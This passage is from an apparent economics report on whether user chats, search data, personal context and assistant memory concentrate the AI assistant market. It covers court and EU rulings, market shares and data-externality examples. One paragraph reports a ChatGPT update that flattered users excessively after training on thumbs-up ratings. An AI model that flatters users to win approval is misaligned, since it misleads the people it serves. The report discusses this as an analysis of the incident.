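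A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and could not do so as effectively by less intrusive means. It gave weight to the posts being public, and so also accessible to search engines, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, because Meta did not combine one person's data from two services. These were urgent proceedings, so the court made only a preliminary assessment.

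The reasoning that helped Meta on privacy also makes its posts look less like an exclusive asset, because a rival developer may be able to read a post that a search engine can find. In practice Meta still has the advantage, since it can block other firms' crawlers and read its own servers freely. Even so, Meta's personal agent, Muse, is still far smaller than ChatGPT.

### Chats and ratings in post-training

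Much of post-training works by comparing answers. Developers collect requests, have the assistant write two or more answers to each, and ask people which is best. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant until the second model scores its answers highly. Ana's conversation gives developers a request they might not have thought to write, and her thumbs-down gives them a judgement of the answer. Both can help developers see where the assistant fails and make it better at following instructions.

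The firm that runs the assistant holds these records, so the number of people who use its search engine or social network doesn't matter directly. What matters is how many of them talk to its assistant and whether it trains on what they write. King and colleagues compared the six developers' policies as they stood in May 2025 and added Anthropic's later change:

| Developer | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Trains on data from its other products | Offers a way to refuse |
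|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Policies silent, but a notice in its chatbot allows it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Not stated | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

The study is inconsistent about Google, listing it in one place as offering an opt-out and in another as having no clear one. The researchers also could not tell whether, for example, Google trains Gemini on what people write in Google Docs. Policies show what a company allows itself to do, often with the word "may", rather than what it actually does.

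OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in 2026, states that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model*, also updated in 2026, explains that this training is on by default for free users and for the paid Plus and Pro plans. As with search engines, people who never open the settings keep the default. People who opt out may still send OpenAI a whole conversation for training when they rate an answer.

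Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses consumers' chats if they "choose to allow" it, or if it flags a conversation for safety review. King and colleagues at Stanford call the same policy opt-out. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic asks each user but preselects "yes".

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business customers, including companies that build products on its models. An AI developer can therefore have heavy business use but learn little from it directly.

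### How much chats add

OpenAI's policy gives no figure for how much ChatGPT gains from its users' conversations. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in, and by then King and colleagues already counted it among the frontier developers. A firm could evidently get that far without a large supply of its users' conversations. Anthropic then changed the policy and, for users who allow training, extended the time it keeps chats from 30 days to five years, so it must expect those chats to have some value.

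More ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and later traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had rewarded answers they enjoyed, and those answers were not always good.

User data can also create a loop without improving the underlying model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. Its example is Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. As programmers accept or reject Cursor's suggestions, the company learns where a particular model fails and how best to instruct it. That makes the same developer's next model cheaper to adapt, relative to a rival's.

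In their theoretical model, a developer may charge little at first to encourage this learning, then earn the money back from a company that finds it costly to leave. If the company's experience carries over to other models, the developer has more trouble keeping it as a customer. Here the company in the middle owns the records, so a developer could benefit from the loop without seeing any conversations. The researchers assume these conditions and work out the consequences, but they do not measure how strong the learning is.

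### What developers use instead

A developer with few users can pay people to write requests and judge answers. The policies in the Stanford study show that Google and OpenAI both train on examples that people have annotated. Hired experts are better than users for some subjects. For example, a doctor can see that a confident answer about a drug dose is wrong, while a patient might give it a thumbs-up.

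Practice tasks are exercises that a computer can mark. For example, the model writes a program, the computer runs tests on it, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The developer can repeat this millions of times without any users. The method suits mathematics and programming much better than advice on a difficult letter to a relative, because no test can mark the letter.

Synthetic data is training material that a model writes, such as ten thousand questions about leaking appliances with worked answers. It costs little, but the model can pass on its own mistakes, so developers have to check and filter the data.

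All of these cost money, which favours rich firms whether or not they own a platform. They are weakest where only users know the answer. An expert can judge whether advice about a dishwasher is sensible, but only Ana knows whether the leak stopped. Similarly, only real users can show a developer what people want from an assistant.

OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a social network or a search engine. This is strong evidence that a platform's store of posts is not necessary to build a good model. It is weaker evidence about chats, because OpenAI has had plenty of them from its own popular assistant since 2022. It also doesn't show whether a firm with a good model can find the right web pages or read Ana's receipt, since both depend on more than the model.

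### Search data in grounding

When Ana asks about her leak, an assistant with a search function turns the question into one or more queries, retrieves pages, reads them and writes an answer. The language model reads the pages and writes the answer, while a separate search component finds the pages. As in ordinary search, records of past use help the search component decide which pages to store and how to rank them. Records of how people reworded a vague query also show what they meant by it.

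In July 2026 the European Commission applied this reasoning to AI assistants, in a decision on how Google must share search data with rivals. According to PPC Land, the Commission accepts that ChatGPT, Claude and Vibe, from the French developer Mistral, have innovative language models. But it argues that Google's chatbots are better at searching for and retrieving web content because Google Search has accumulated so much data on queries, rankings, views and clicks. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that one aim of the decision is to keep Google Search's advantage from extending to those chatbots. Rivals may use the data for grounding but not to train general-purpose models, so the Commission's concern is search rather than the models themselves.

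Testimony from the American search case supports part of this argument. In extracts published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, agreed that the Gemini app draws on a subset of Google's search ranking when it grounds an answer. Google's ranking learns from users' clicks, so those clicks can improve what Gemini finds. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, estimated that slightly more than half of what its users want depends on rare queries. Michael Schechter of Microsoft said that if few people search Bing for local places, Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, may fail to write a good query for a nearby pizza restaurant. OpenAI and Microsoft compete with Google and could gain from access to its data.

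Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of the distinct queries typed into Google came from one person each, according to figures PPC Land takes from the decision. Google already offered a search dataset from which it removed queries that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed. That rule and a similar one for results together removed at least 90% of distinct queries and 30% to 40% of all searches. The removed queries could easily include a question about one model of dishwasher.

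None of this measures how much better Gemini is at finding pages. PPC Land's account covers the first 1,130 paragraphs of the Commission's reasoning and mentions no test in which the chatbots answered the same questions. A direct test would run one language model twice, once with Google's search results and once with Bing's, and have assessors compare the answers without knowing which was which. If the answers were about equally good, any lead Gemini has would have to come from something other than Google's search results.

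The Bing estimate of Allcott and colleagues is a poor guide here because it concerns what people click. Suppose the right repair instructions are in the fourth result. A person who reads only the first result will miss them, while an assistant that reads the first ten results will find them, though this takes more time and computing. Better ranking may therefore help an assistant less than it helps a person. But neither will find the instructions if they are missing from the index, and this may be the more serious problem for rare questions.

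### Alphabet's objections

Most of the objections PPC Land reports are legal. Google's parent, Alphabet, told the Commission that chatbots are virtual assistants and not search engines, partly because people don't use them to reach a particular website. It also said that Gemini is a separate product from Google Search and that the law doesn't require Google to support other firms' grounding. The Commission replied that chatbots do supply links and that their search component works like any other search engine. These arguments concern who is entitled to the data and don't address whether the data gives Gemini its advantage.

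Alphabet also calls the order expropriation, arguing that rivals could use detailed records to copy the output of its algorithms and free-ride on its investment. That objection implies that the records are valuable, as does Alphabet's internal work on pricing them, in which one method produced a total of $20 billion to $25 billion. In the search dispute, however, Google maintains that extra data brings only modest gains.

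Both claims can be true because the same extra searches help a small rival far more than they help Google. The data's value to a rival therefore does not measure how much Gemini gains from it.

Alphabet's Kent Walker said the order would expose "Europeans' private searches" to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September 2026 Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A serious privacy risk would be a reason not to share the data, but not evidence that the data is unimportant.

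Public responses to the Commission's consultation are weak evidence for either side. Alphabet urged more than 60 outside parties to take part and confirmed that it had paid several respondents. The Commission's other sources included firms that wanted the data, and Alphabet complained that the Commission relied on "self-interested third parties".

### Other ways to search the web

An AI assistant can buy search results from another company. Most of Google's challengers send at least some queries to a larger search engine, and in 2025 ChatGPT also used outside search providers. But few firms sell search results, and a supplier can change its terms. PPC Land reports that Microsoft withdrew its Bing search service for developers in August 2025 and that the replacement costs 40% to 483% more.

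A firm can also build its own index. The Commission describes one unnamed company that is building a search engine to handle about 80% of its traffic, with rented results for the rest. Crawling the web is expensive, and many large sites allow only a handful of crawlers. Nearly all of them allow Google's because they need to appear in its results. Google's advantage in indexing comes from its power over the sites that supply its content as much as from its users' clicks.

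Finally, an assistant collects searches from its own users. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, it now receives about three times as many as Bing. It gets few clicks from them, but it records when someone rejects an answer and asks again.

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a firm can build a leading model without owning a search engine, but the firm still needs access to one to ground its answers. Their success therefore doesn't eliminate the advantage in search data. ChatGPT's growth shows that an assistant can attract a billion people with outside help. On this evidence, Google's search data is more likely to raise rivals' costs and worsen some of their answers to unusual questions than to keep them out of the market.

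### Personal context

An AI assistant can find out which dishwasher Ana has by reading the receipt in her inbox. This improves the answer she gets but doesn't change the model, so other people's receipts can't replace hers. Google holds the receipt if she uses Gmail, and Microsoft holds it if she uses Outlook. Google's Android phones also hold information about where their users have been and which apps they use.

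King and colleagues found that by May 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had assistants that carried details from one conversation to the next. Microsoft and OpenAI had turned the feature on by default. ChatGPT could also use these details to phrase its web searches. This could help a rival with weaker search data make up some of the difference, because a search that includes a dishwasher's exact model number is easier to answer than one for "dishwasher leaking".

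An assistant without a platform's records can get information from Ana instead, who can type in the model number, upload the receipt or give it access to her inbox. This is easy for one receipt but tedious for ten years of mail, appointments and locations. Direct access also works only if her email provider and phone allow it. Once an assistant has built up its own memory, she has another reason to stay with it.

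Rival AI assistants had only restricted access to important functions on Android, which 60% of EU users have on their phones, while Google's had full access, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). From July 2027, people should be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, have it book a taxi in another app, or ask it about a place they recently visited. The Commission does not estimate how many users Google's rivals lost because of the restrictions.

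Google replies that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Walker also objected that the rules would remove safeguards such as Google's vetting of other firms' assistants. This objection is serious, because a malicious assistant that can read messages and act in other apps could do far more damage than a leak of anonymous searches. But someone other than a competitor could do the vetting.

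An assistant can use personal context without training on it, so the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models has no bearing on the advantage of holding a user's personal data. ChatGPT's growth is more relevant. It reached 1.2 billion users even though OpenAI owned no phone operating system or email service, so people will evidently use an assistant that starts out knowing nothing about them. The company that runs Ana's email has almost no advantage when she asks why dishwashers leak, but a much larger one when she asks an assistant to find the receipt, check the warranty and book a repair for an afternoon when she is at home.

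## Do AI assistants end up in the same hands

Ana can ask any assistant why dishwashers leak. She may pick the one already on her phone, the one that knows about her kitchen, or the one that gives the best answers. If most people choose an assistant because it is already on their device or knows about them, the companies that own phones, browsers and email services will probably own the leading assistants too. A company with a good model but no platform has a chance if people choose based on the quality of the answers.

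Much of the evidence on concentration in AI concerns models rather than assistants. A developer can sell other companies access to its model, while an assistant is the service people open, with its own app, memory and place on the phone. Even if dozens of companies sold good models, two or three assistants could have nearly all the users.

### Distribution and device functions

Google has built Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its Workspace office software, so people come across it without downloading anything, according to the Taiwanese news report *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026). Google also pays for places on other companies' devices. In an August 2026 brief to the appeals court in the Google search case, the American Economic Liberties Project said Google has been paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones. The group argues that Google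 is using the payments that built its search monopoly to dominate AI as well. Judge Mehta's order restricts exclusive deals for Google's search and AI products but lets Google keep paying for default positions.

The group's other example is weaker. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri. Apple pays Google $1 billion and keeps the relationship with Siri's users. In Thompson's terms, Apple is the aggregator and Google is a supplier it could replace. The group answers that Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year for search, so on balance Google still subsidises Apple. That would matter if the search payments helped Google win the Siri contract, but the two sums alone don't show that they did. The deal would contribute to a data feedback loop only if Google kept records of what people ask Siri.

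A default assistant may also have less power than a default search engine. Many people in the Bing experiment stayed with Google because they did not know what Bing was like. More than a billion people have already sought out ChatGPT, so a Galaxy owner who finds Gemini on her new phone may well know ChatGPT too. Defaults probably matter more for people who have never used an assistant, and for small requests such as setting a timer, where opening another app takes longer than the task.

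Limits on device functions are harder for users to get round than defaults, because a user can change a default but can't give a rival assistant access to functions that are closed to other companies. On Android phones, Gemini can carry out tasks across more than 40 apps, and Google reports that about 63% of Gemini's users speak to it rather than type. Rival assistants have had only restricted access to functions like these. The European Commission has ordered Google to open them from July 2027. A smarter assistant is of little use for booking a taxi by voice if it can't operate the taxi app.

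### How fast Gemini has grown

The American Economic Liberties Project says that Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market has quadrupled since December 2024, from 7% to nearly 30%. It adds that the Gemini app has 950 million monthly users, nearly as many as ChatGPT's one billion. Three measurement firms offer an independent check on the share:

| Firm and date | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
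|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, end of May 2026 | Users of assistant apps | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Comscore, June 2026 | Prompts in the United States | 50% | 30% | – |
| Similarweb, October 2026 | Traffic to AI websites | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |

These figures support "nearly 30%" for the middle of 2026. The starting point of 7% is more doubtful. Apptopia put Gemini at 14.7% of the app market in January 2025, a month after that starting point, and by its count Gemini's share had not quite doubled by early 2026. Gemini's web share has also fallen since the spring. Similarweb had it at about 27.8% around May, 25.6% in August and 24.2% in October, while ChatGPT's share rose slightly from April. Even so, Gemini's web share is up from 13.6% a year earlier.

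Similarweb leaves out mobile apps, so it misses much of Gemini's use on Android phones, where Google's distribution advantage should be greatest. Gemini could therefore be losing share on the web while gaining it on phones.

Comparing Gemini's 950 million users with ChatGPT's one billion makes Gemini look closer to ChatGPT than it is, because Gemini's count is monthly and ChatGPT's is weekly. A monthly count includes anyone who opened the app even once that month. OpenAI told The Verge, a technology news site, that ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in July, as 林 reports. Sensor Tower's estimate of 662 million Gemini users, cited in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), is lower than the 750 million that Google had announced four months earlier. On the other hand, Google's count leaves out the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, as well as AI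 Mode, which has more than a billion monthly users. People who read AI answers in Google Search may not think of this as using an assistant, but it gives them less reason to open ChatGPT.

Headlines in June reported that ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time, but it still had more than a billion monthly users, as Hale (2026) notes in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Sensor Tower gave ChatGPT 1.1 billion users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each figure by that assistant's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time, so the firm seems to have added up the users of all the assistants, counting anyone who uses two of them twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%, although nobody has left.

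Claude's share of web traffic grew fastest of the three, from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year, although its developer, Anthropic, owns no platform. This is hard to reconcile with the American Economic Liberties Project's claim that Anthropic and Meta, which Mehta had named as possible challengers to Google, have "retreated from consumer-facing competition". Meta also launched Muse in the same month as the group's brief. The group's point that both companies depend heavily on Google is better supported. Anthropic has committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, and Meta uses Gemini so heavily that Google has capped its usage. Google can therefore earn money from rival assistants even where its own loses to them, but that advantage comes from its data centres rather than its user data.

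### Growth without a platform

ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in June 2026, about ten weeks before Gemini, although OpenAI had no established platform to promote it on. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) explains why a newcomer could do this by comparing AI with search and social media, where network effects, data feedback loops and prices of zero worked together.

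Network effects are weak for AI assistants because a person's answers are no better if their friends use the same assistant. Asoni and colleagues think that data feedback loops are weak as well, because a conversation is much harder to learn from than a click on a search result. And since each answer takes computing power, developers charge for their better models, so an entrant can undercut them, which a rival to Google Search could not do because search was free.

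The point about prices applies better to businesses than to Ana, who can use ChatGPT for free with advertisements. Asoni and colleagues also warn that all this could change once assistants rely more on personal data. Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research was done, and the other three have advised technology firms on competition cases, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI.

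### Competition among models

AI model developers compete hard. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the price of a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also finds that eight developers now have a model that offers the best quality available at its price, compared with two developers three years ago. A model usually holds that position for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it.

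*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar turnover in records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. In December 2025 the ten most popular models handled about 60% of the text passing through it, and none of the ten had existed in February. Anthropic had half of all use early in the year, Google then led with just over 40%, and Elon Musk's company xAI took much of both companies' share in late August with a cheap model for programmers. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

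Part of the competition comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make the model work, so any company with enough computers can run it. These models, which Demirer and colleagues call open-source, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, and more than 20 companies offer some of them. Yet most customers pay for closed models. In the paper's monthly data, the open models' share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Buyers may trust a familiar brand more, or the tests may miss differences that matter to them.

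The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. One firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculates that the index for the sale of model answers fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, the equivalent of going from about two equal firms to about five.

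The same sum is higher for assistants. With Similarweb's October shares, ChatGPT contributes 55.7² = 3,102, Gemini 586 and Claude 132, for a total of about 3,820 before counting any smaller service. That is equivalent to between two and three equal firms. Website traffic is a rough substitute for sales, so the two indices are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A programmer on OpenRouter can switch to a better model in minutes, without losing saved memory or having to change a default. Ordinary people seem to switch more slowly, so turnover among models is weak evidence that assistants will stay competitive.

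### Using several models

In May 2025 Asoni and colleagues surveyed organisations and found that 80% used AI tools built on more than one developer's model or on several models, and 38% used four or more models. They sent the survey to the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5% of the people on it gave usable answers, so the 281 who answered this question were probably keener on AI than most managers.

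Demirer and colleagues looked at which AI models companies bought through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In any given month, about half of the companies used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a company that used two models may have been buying both from OpenAI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms are mostly experimenting.

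Trying rival products still matters for competition. In the Bing experiment, people paid to try the other search engine were far more likely to choose it afterwards. A company that sends 5% of its work to a second model has already learned how good it is, and can move the other 95% if its main supplier raises prices. But as long as the company stays, the main supplier collects most of the money and usage records.

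### The cost argument for concentration

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) gives a reason to expect few firms even if user data were worthless. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and each further answer costs little, so the firm with the most customers can spread the cost of training most thinly. The argument also covers the vast amounts of text that training requires, according to *AI monopolies*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the study. But a rich company can gather or license much of that text before it has any users.

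Suppose customers spend R a year on AI, answering all their questions costs V, and each firm must spend F a year on training to stay in the market. The firms can cover their costs only if their number, n, satisfies

n ≤ (R − V) / F

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives three figures for ChatGPT that can be used in the formula: $13 billion of revenue, perhaps $5 billion for answering questions, and $1 billion for training a new model. If these described a whole market, it could support eight firms. If training cost $4 billion, it could support only two. With training at $1 billion, a price war that cut revenue to $7 billion would also leave room for only two. If prices fell all the way to the cost of answering, no firm would recover what it had spent on training, and firms would leave until the survivors could raise prices again.

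This formula does not include user data. If only three assistants were left in 2030, their companies might have learned things from users that no competitor could learn, or the competitors might simply have run out of money. A concentrated market would therefore not confirm the data argument by itself, and if the competitors had run out of money, forcing the remaining companies to share their data would not bring the others back.

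Goldstein and Salib think the cost argument fails too. They accept that training is expensive, but argue that it costs little compared with what customers will spend, and that followers pay much less than leaders. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million leaves out the research behind V3, but reply that others can now copy the result without repeating that research. They argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for abilities that older models lack, and only for about six months.

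They also expect products to differ. If some people prefer Claude for programming and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, no single firm can serve everyone well, and several firms can charge more than it costs them to answer a question.

Goldstein and Salib's estimate of fixed costs is probably too low. A firm that wants to stay at the frontier has to train a new model every few months and also pay for researchers and failed attempts. They attribute the leading developers' large losses mainly to research and growth rather than to past models failing to pay for themselves. But if a firm has to keep spending on research to avoid falling behind, that spending is a fixed cost. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. Much of this is for general cloud services, but few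 companies could afford even a tenth of it.

Cheap followers also limit leaders only where customers will accept a model behind the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers, who accounted for nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter, use models close to the frontier, while people translating text choose much weaker ones. A follower could take the translation business and leave programming to three or four rich firms.

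Goldstein and Salib go further than most in discounting user data. They argue that developers now improve models mainly with practice tasks, so user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". They allow that it might matter again if a model had to learn a trade, such as an electrician's, by watching people work. Their claim is about models, and they deliberately leave out firms that own several stages of the business, so it doesn't cover the advantages Google may gain from its search records or the contents of Ana's inbox. Korinek and Vipra, by contrast, worry especially that model developers will combine with makers of chips and consumer products.

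### What memory ties down and what a user can move

An assistant's memory could make the market for assistants less open than the market for models. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that leading firms will keep a larger share of users in the long run unless people can take their memories with them. The paper reasons that someone who has spent years telling an assistant about her work, health and family would have to teach a new one from the beginning, and may also feel that she is losing a confidant. It offers this as a proposition for others to test and includes no measurements.

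Ana's assistant may keep three kinds of record: her past conversations, short notes it has written about her ("has a gas pipe behind the dishwasher"), and an index for finding relevant notes. Conversations and notes are text, so she can in principle move them to any other assistant. EU law gives people the right to obtain personal data they have given a company and pass it to another, although this may not cover conclusions the company has drawn about them. Companies also have a reason to help customers leave their rivals. *MemShift* (2026), a study of memories that assistants derive from conversations, cites a Google page on importing from other AI platforms to Gemini.

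The index is harder to move. Many systems search their notes by turning each one into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar lists. Different models produce different lists for the same sentence, so a new model searching the old lists may miss the right notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that one such system missed 40% of the notes it needed in a test of this kind of move, and that mixing old and new lists half and half also made the search worse. Ana's new assistant might have the note about the gas pipe but fail to find it, and tell her to drill there.

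Rebuilding the index from the original text does not always work. In the same study, keeping the full history allowed recovery when moving between models in one direction but not the other. Facts stored as simple linked statements, such as "Ana – owns – dishwasher", moved well, at least in the tasks tested.

A developer can avoid most of these losses by making the memory portable. *MIGRO* (2026) tested a memory system that keeps what it has learned separate from any one model. After moving to a new model and continuing to learn, it scored 45.13 overall, against 45.19 for a memory the new model rebuilt from the entire history. The move also saved 740 runs of the model. The technical obstacle is therefore small, but a company that fears losing customers has little reason to remove it.

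Even a perfect export leaves some things behind. Ana's permission for the assistant to read her mail and calendar does not move with the file, so she has to connect each account again, and the new assistant may not have the same access on her phone. The export also contains only what was stored when she made it. If she uses two assistants after that, each gets only part of the new information about her, and she has to keep copying notes between them. Memory can therefore discourage multi-homing even where it doesn't prevent switching.

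Nobody has yet measured how many people stay with an assistant because of what it remembers about them. Claude's share of web traffic rose fivefold in a year, which suggests that many people are still willing to try a new assistant. But assistants have not yet stored much about most people, and some of Claude's new visitors probably kept using ChatGPT as well.

### Agents: a way round platforms or a new one

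An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks rather than just answering questions, for example by comparing repair firms and booking one. Agents could weaken existing platforms by checking several services every time. About a third of the people in the Bing experiment never reconsidered their search engine, and an agent could do that for them. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes a further use, in which a person downloads her data from all her platforms and lets an agent use it on her behalf. Each platform holds data on only one part of her life, such as what she watches or buys, and has commercial reasons not to share it.

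The same paper concedes that this usually means sending everything to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would then know more about her than any single platform did. It predicts that the problem will pass as people run models on their own devices. For now, the effort of downloading the files and the cost of processing them will probably put most people off.

An agent could also become an aggregator. Suppose twelve local firms can fix Ana's dishwasher. A search page shows her several of them, and in the experiment on Google's rankings, the first result got 43% of clicks and the others shared the rest. If her agent books the repair without showing her a list, the firm it picks gets the whole job. Repair firms would then have more reason to pay to be picked than they now have to pay for a place on Google's page, and Ana would find it harder to notice a poor choice.

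Agents don't fit Thompson's definition perfectly, because an aggregator spends almost nothing to serve one more user. The OECD points out that agents process far more text per task than chatbots do, so the cost of each task can rise even while models get cheaper. If the user pays for that computing, the agent's provider has some reason to serve her well, but if the repair firm pays, the agent will resemble a search engine funded by advertising.

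OpenRouter already plays both parts on a small scale. It lets software developers switch models easily, which makes model sellers compete, and it charges those developers 5.5% when they buy credit. Its power over them is limited, though, because they can also buy directly from the model developers. Whether Ana's agent has more power over her will depend on whether another agent can reach the same services. A company that controls the phone can give its own agent better access than other agents, and the OECD warns that firms may prefer agents bundled with security products from large suppliers they already use.

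Policy analysts disagree about how to respond. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026), of a German policy centre, call personalised agents the next competitive frontier but still consider computing power the main bottleneck. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warns against copying rules written for today's large platforms, since AI might disrupt those platforms. Both sides are arguing mostly from theory, because few people have used agents long enough to show whether users stick to one.

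### What the next few years could show

The EU's opening of Android in July 2027 will be the best available test of how much distribution matters. If rival assistants gain users on European Android phones but not on American ones, lack of access to the phone was holding them back. If nothing changes, Gemini's position depends on something else, such as the quality of its answers or people's habits. Researchers should allow a year or more for people to notice, since Europe's choice screens took months to have whatever small effect they had. A quicker test is to compare Gemini's share on Samsung phones, where it is the default, with its share on desktop computers among similar people.

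If a different company had the best model every few months but the assistants' market shares stayed the same, that would suggest that memory locks users in. It would be stronger evidence if users with years of history stayed after a rival released a clearly better model, while recent users switched. The companies have the records that would show this, and a regulator could ask for them.

To separate the effects of user data and fixed costs, researchers could compare developers that spend about the same on training but have very different numbers of users. If user data matters more, the developers with more users should pull ahead. If fixed costs matter more, they should stay level, and the poorer developers should drop out however many users they have. Researchers could also track open-weight models, whose developers learn nothing from people who run the models on other companies' computers.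 If the best of these models stay about six months behind the leaders, conversation records can't be adding much. If the gap widened while their developers spent as much as the leaders, user data would be a likely reason.

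## Why people give up data for little: what one person's data reveals about others

People hand over their chats and clicks for free services and almost never for money. This may be because most people don't mind, but *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation. One person's data also reveals something about other people, who have no say in the exchange. Economists call this a data externality. Once a platform can guess a lot about Ana from people like her, she has little left to protect, so she may accept a low price even if she cares about privacy.

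### Two twins and a platform

Suppose Ana has an identical twin, Eva, and a platform wants to estimate each twin's risk of an inherited illness. Across the population, this risk has a variance of 1. The twins' risks have a correlation of 0.9, where 0 would mean that one twin's risk is no guide to the other's and 1 would mean that the two always match. Each twin can sell a record, such as her search history, that measures her risk with a random error, also of variance 1.

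With no data, the average squared error of the platform's best guess is 1. The amount a record reveals is the amount by which it reduces that error:

| Who sells | Amount revealed about Ana |
|---|---|
| Ana only | 0.5 |
| Eva only | 0.405 |
| Both | 0.627 |

If other people's records already reveal an amount *e* about Ana, her own record adds

(1 − e)² / (2 − e)

When Eva has sold, *e* is 0.405, so Ana's record adds only 0.222.

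Suppose each twin values her privacy at 1.5 per unit revealed, while the platform gains 1 per unit. If Ana had no twin, she would want at least 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for a record worth 0.5 to the platform. They would not make a deal, which is the best outcome because Ana's loss of privacy would outweigh the platform's gain.

If her twin Eva is selling her data, Ana loses only another 0.222 units of privacy by selling too, so she accepts a payment of 0.333. Eva reasons the same way. The platform pays the twins 0.666 in total and gains 1.254, while they lose privacy worth 1.881. Even after the payments, each twin is 0.61 worse off than if neither had sold.

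The twins could try to hold out, since neither would accept 0.333 if she expected the other to refuse. But the platform can offer Ana 0.75, which she would accept whether or not Eva sells. Eva then knows that Ana will sell, so 0.333 is enough for her. The platform pays 1.083 in total and still makes a profit.

Refusing doesn't fully protect a person either. Suppose Ana values privacy at 0.5 per unit and Eva at 3. The platform buys Ana's record for 0.25 but doesn't buy Eva's, because it would cost more than it is worth to the platform. Ana's record reveals 0.405 units of information about Eva, who loses 1.215 and receives nothing. The total harm is 1.465, while the platform gains 0.905.

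Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The market works well if each person who values her privacy more than the platform values her data is unlike everyone else. If even one such person resembles someone who values privacy less, and she values her own privacy enough, people share too much data. Google and Microsoft helped fund the research.

### Crowds instead of twins

Few people have an identical twin, but many people who are loosely similar to someone can together reveal as much about them. Suppose the correlation between any two people is 0.5. By the same formulas, one other person's record reveals 0.125 about Ana, ten people's records reveal 0.385, and a hundred people's reveal 0.485, which is more than her twin's did. With those hundred records, the platform could buy Ana's for 0.26 instead of 0.75. A new rival with no similar users would have to pay the full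 0.75.

In *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020), the harm comes from prices rather than from a dislike of being known. A company buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to estimate how much each would pay. Suppose consumers already know what they want, and other people's data explains 90% of the variance in what each is willing to pay. If that variance is 1, complete data is worth 0.25 per consumer to the producer and leaves each consumer worse off by 0.375. The average price stays the same, but each consumer pays more when she wants the product most. Her own record explains only the remaining 10%, so the company needs to pay her only 0.0375 for it.

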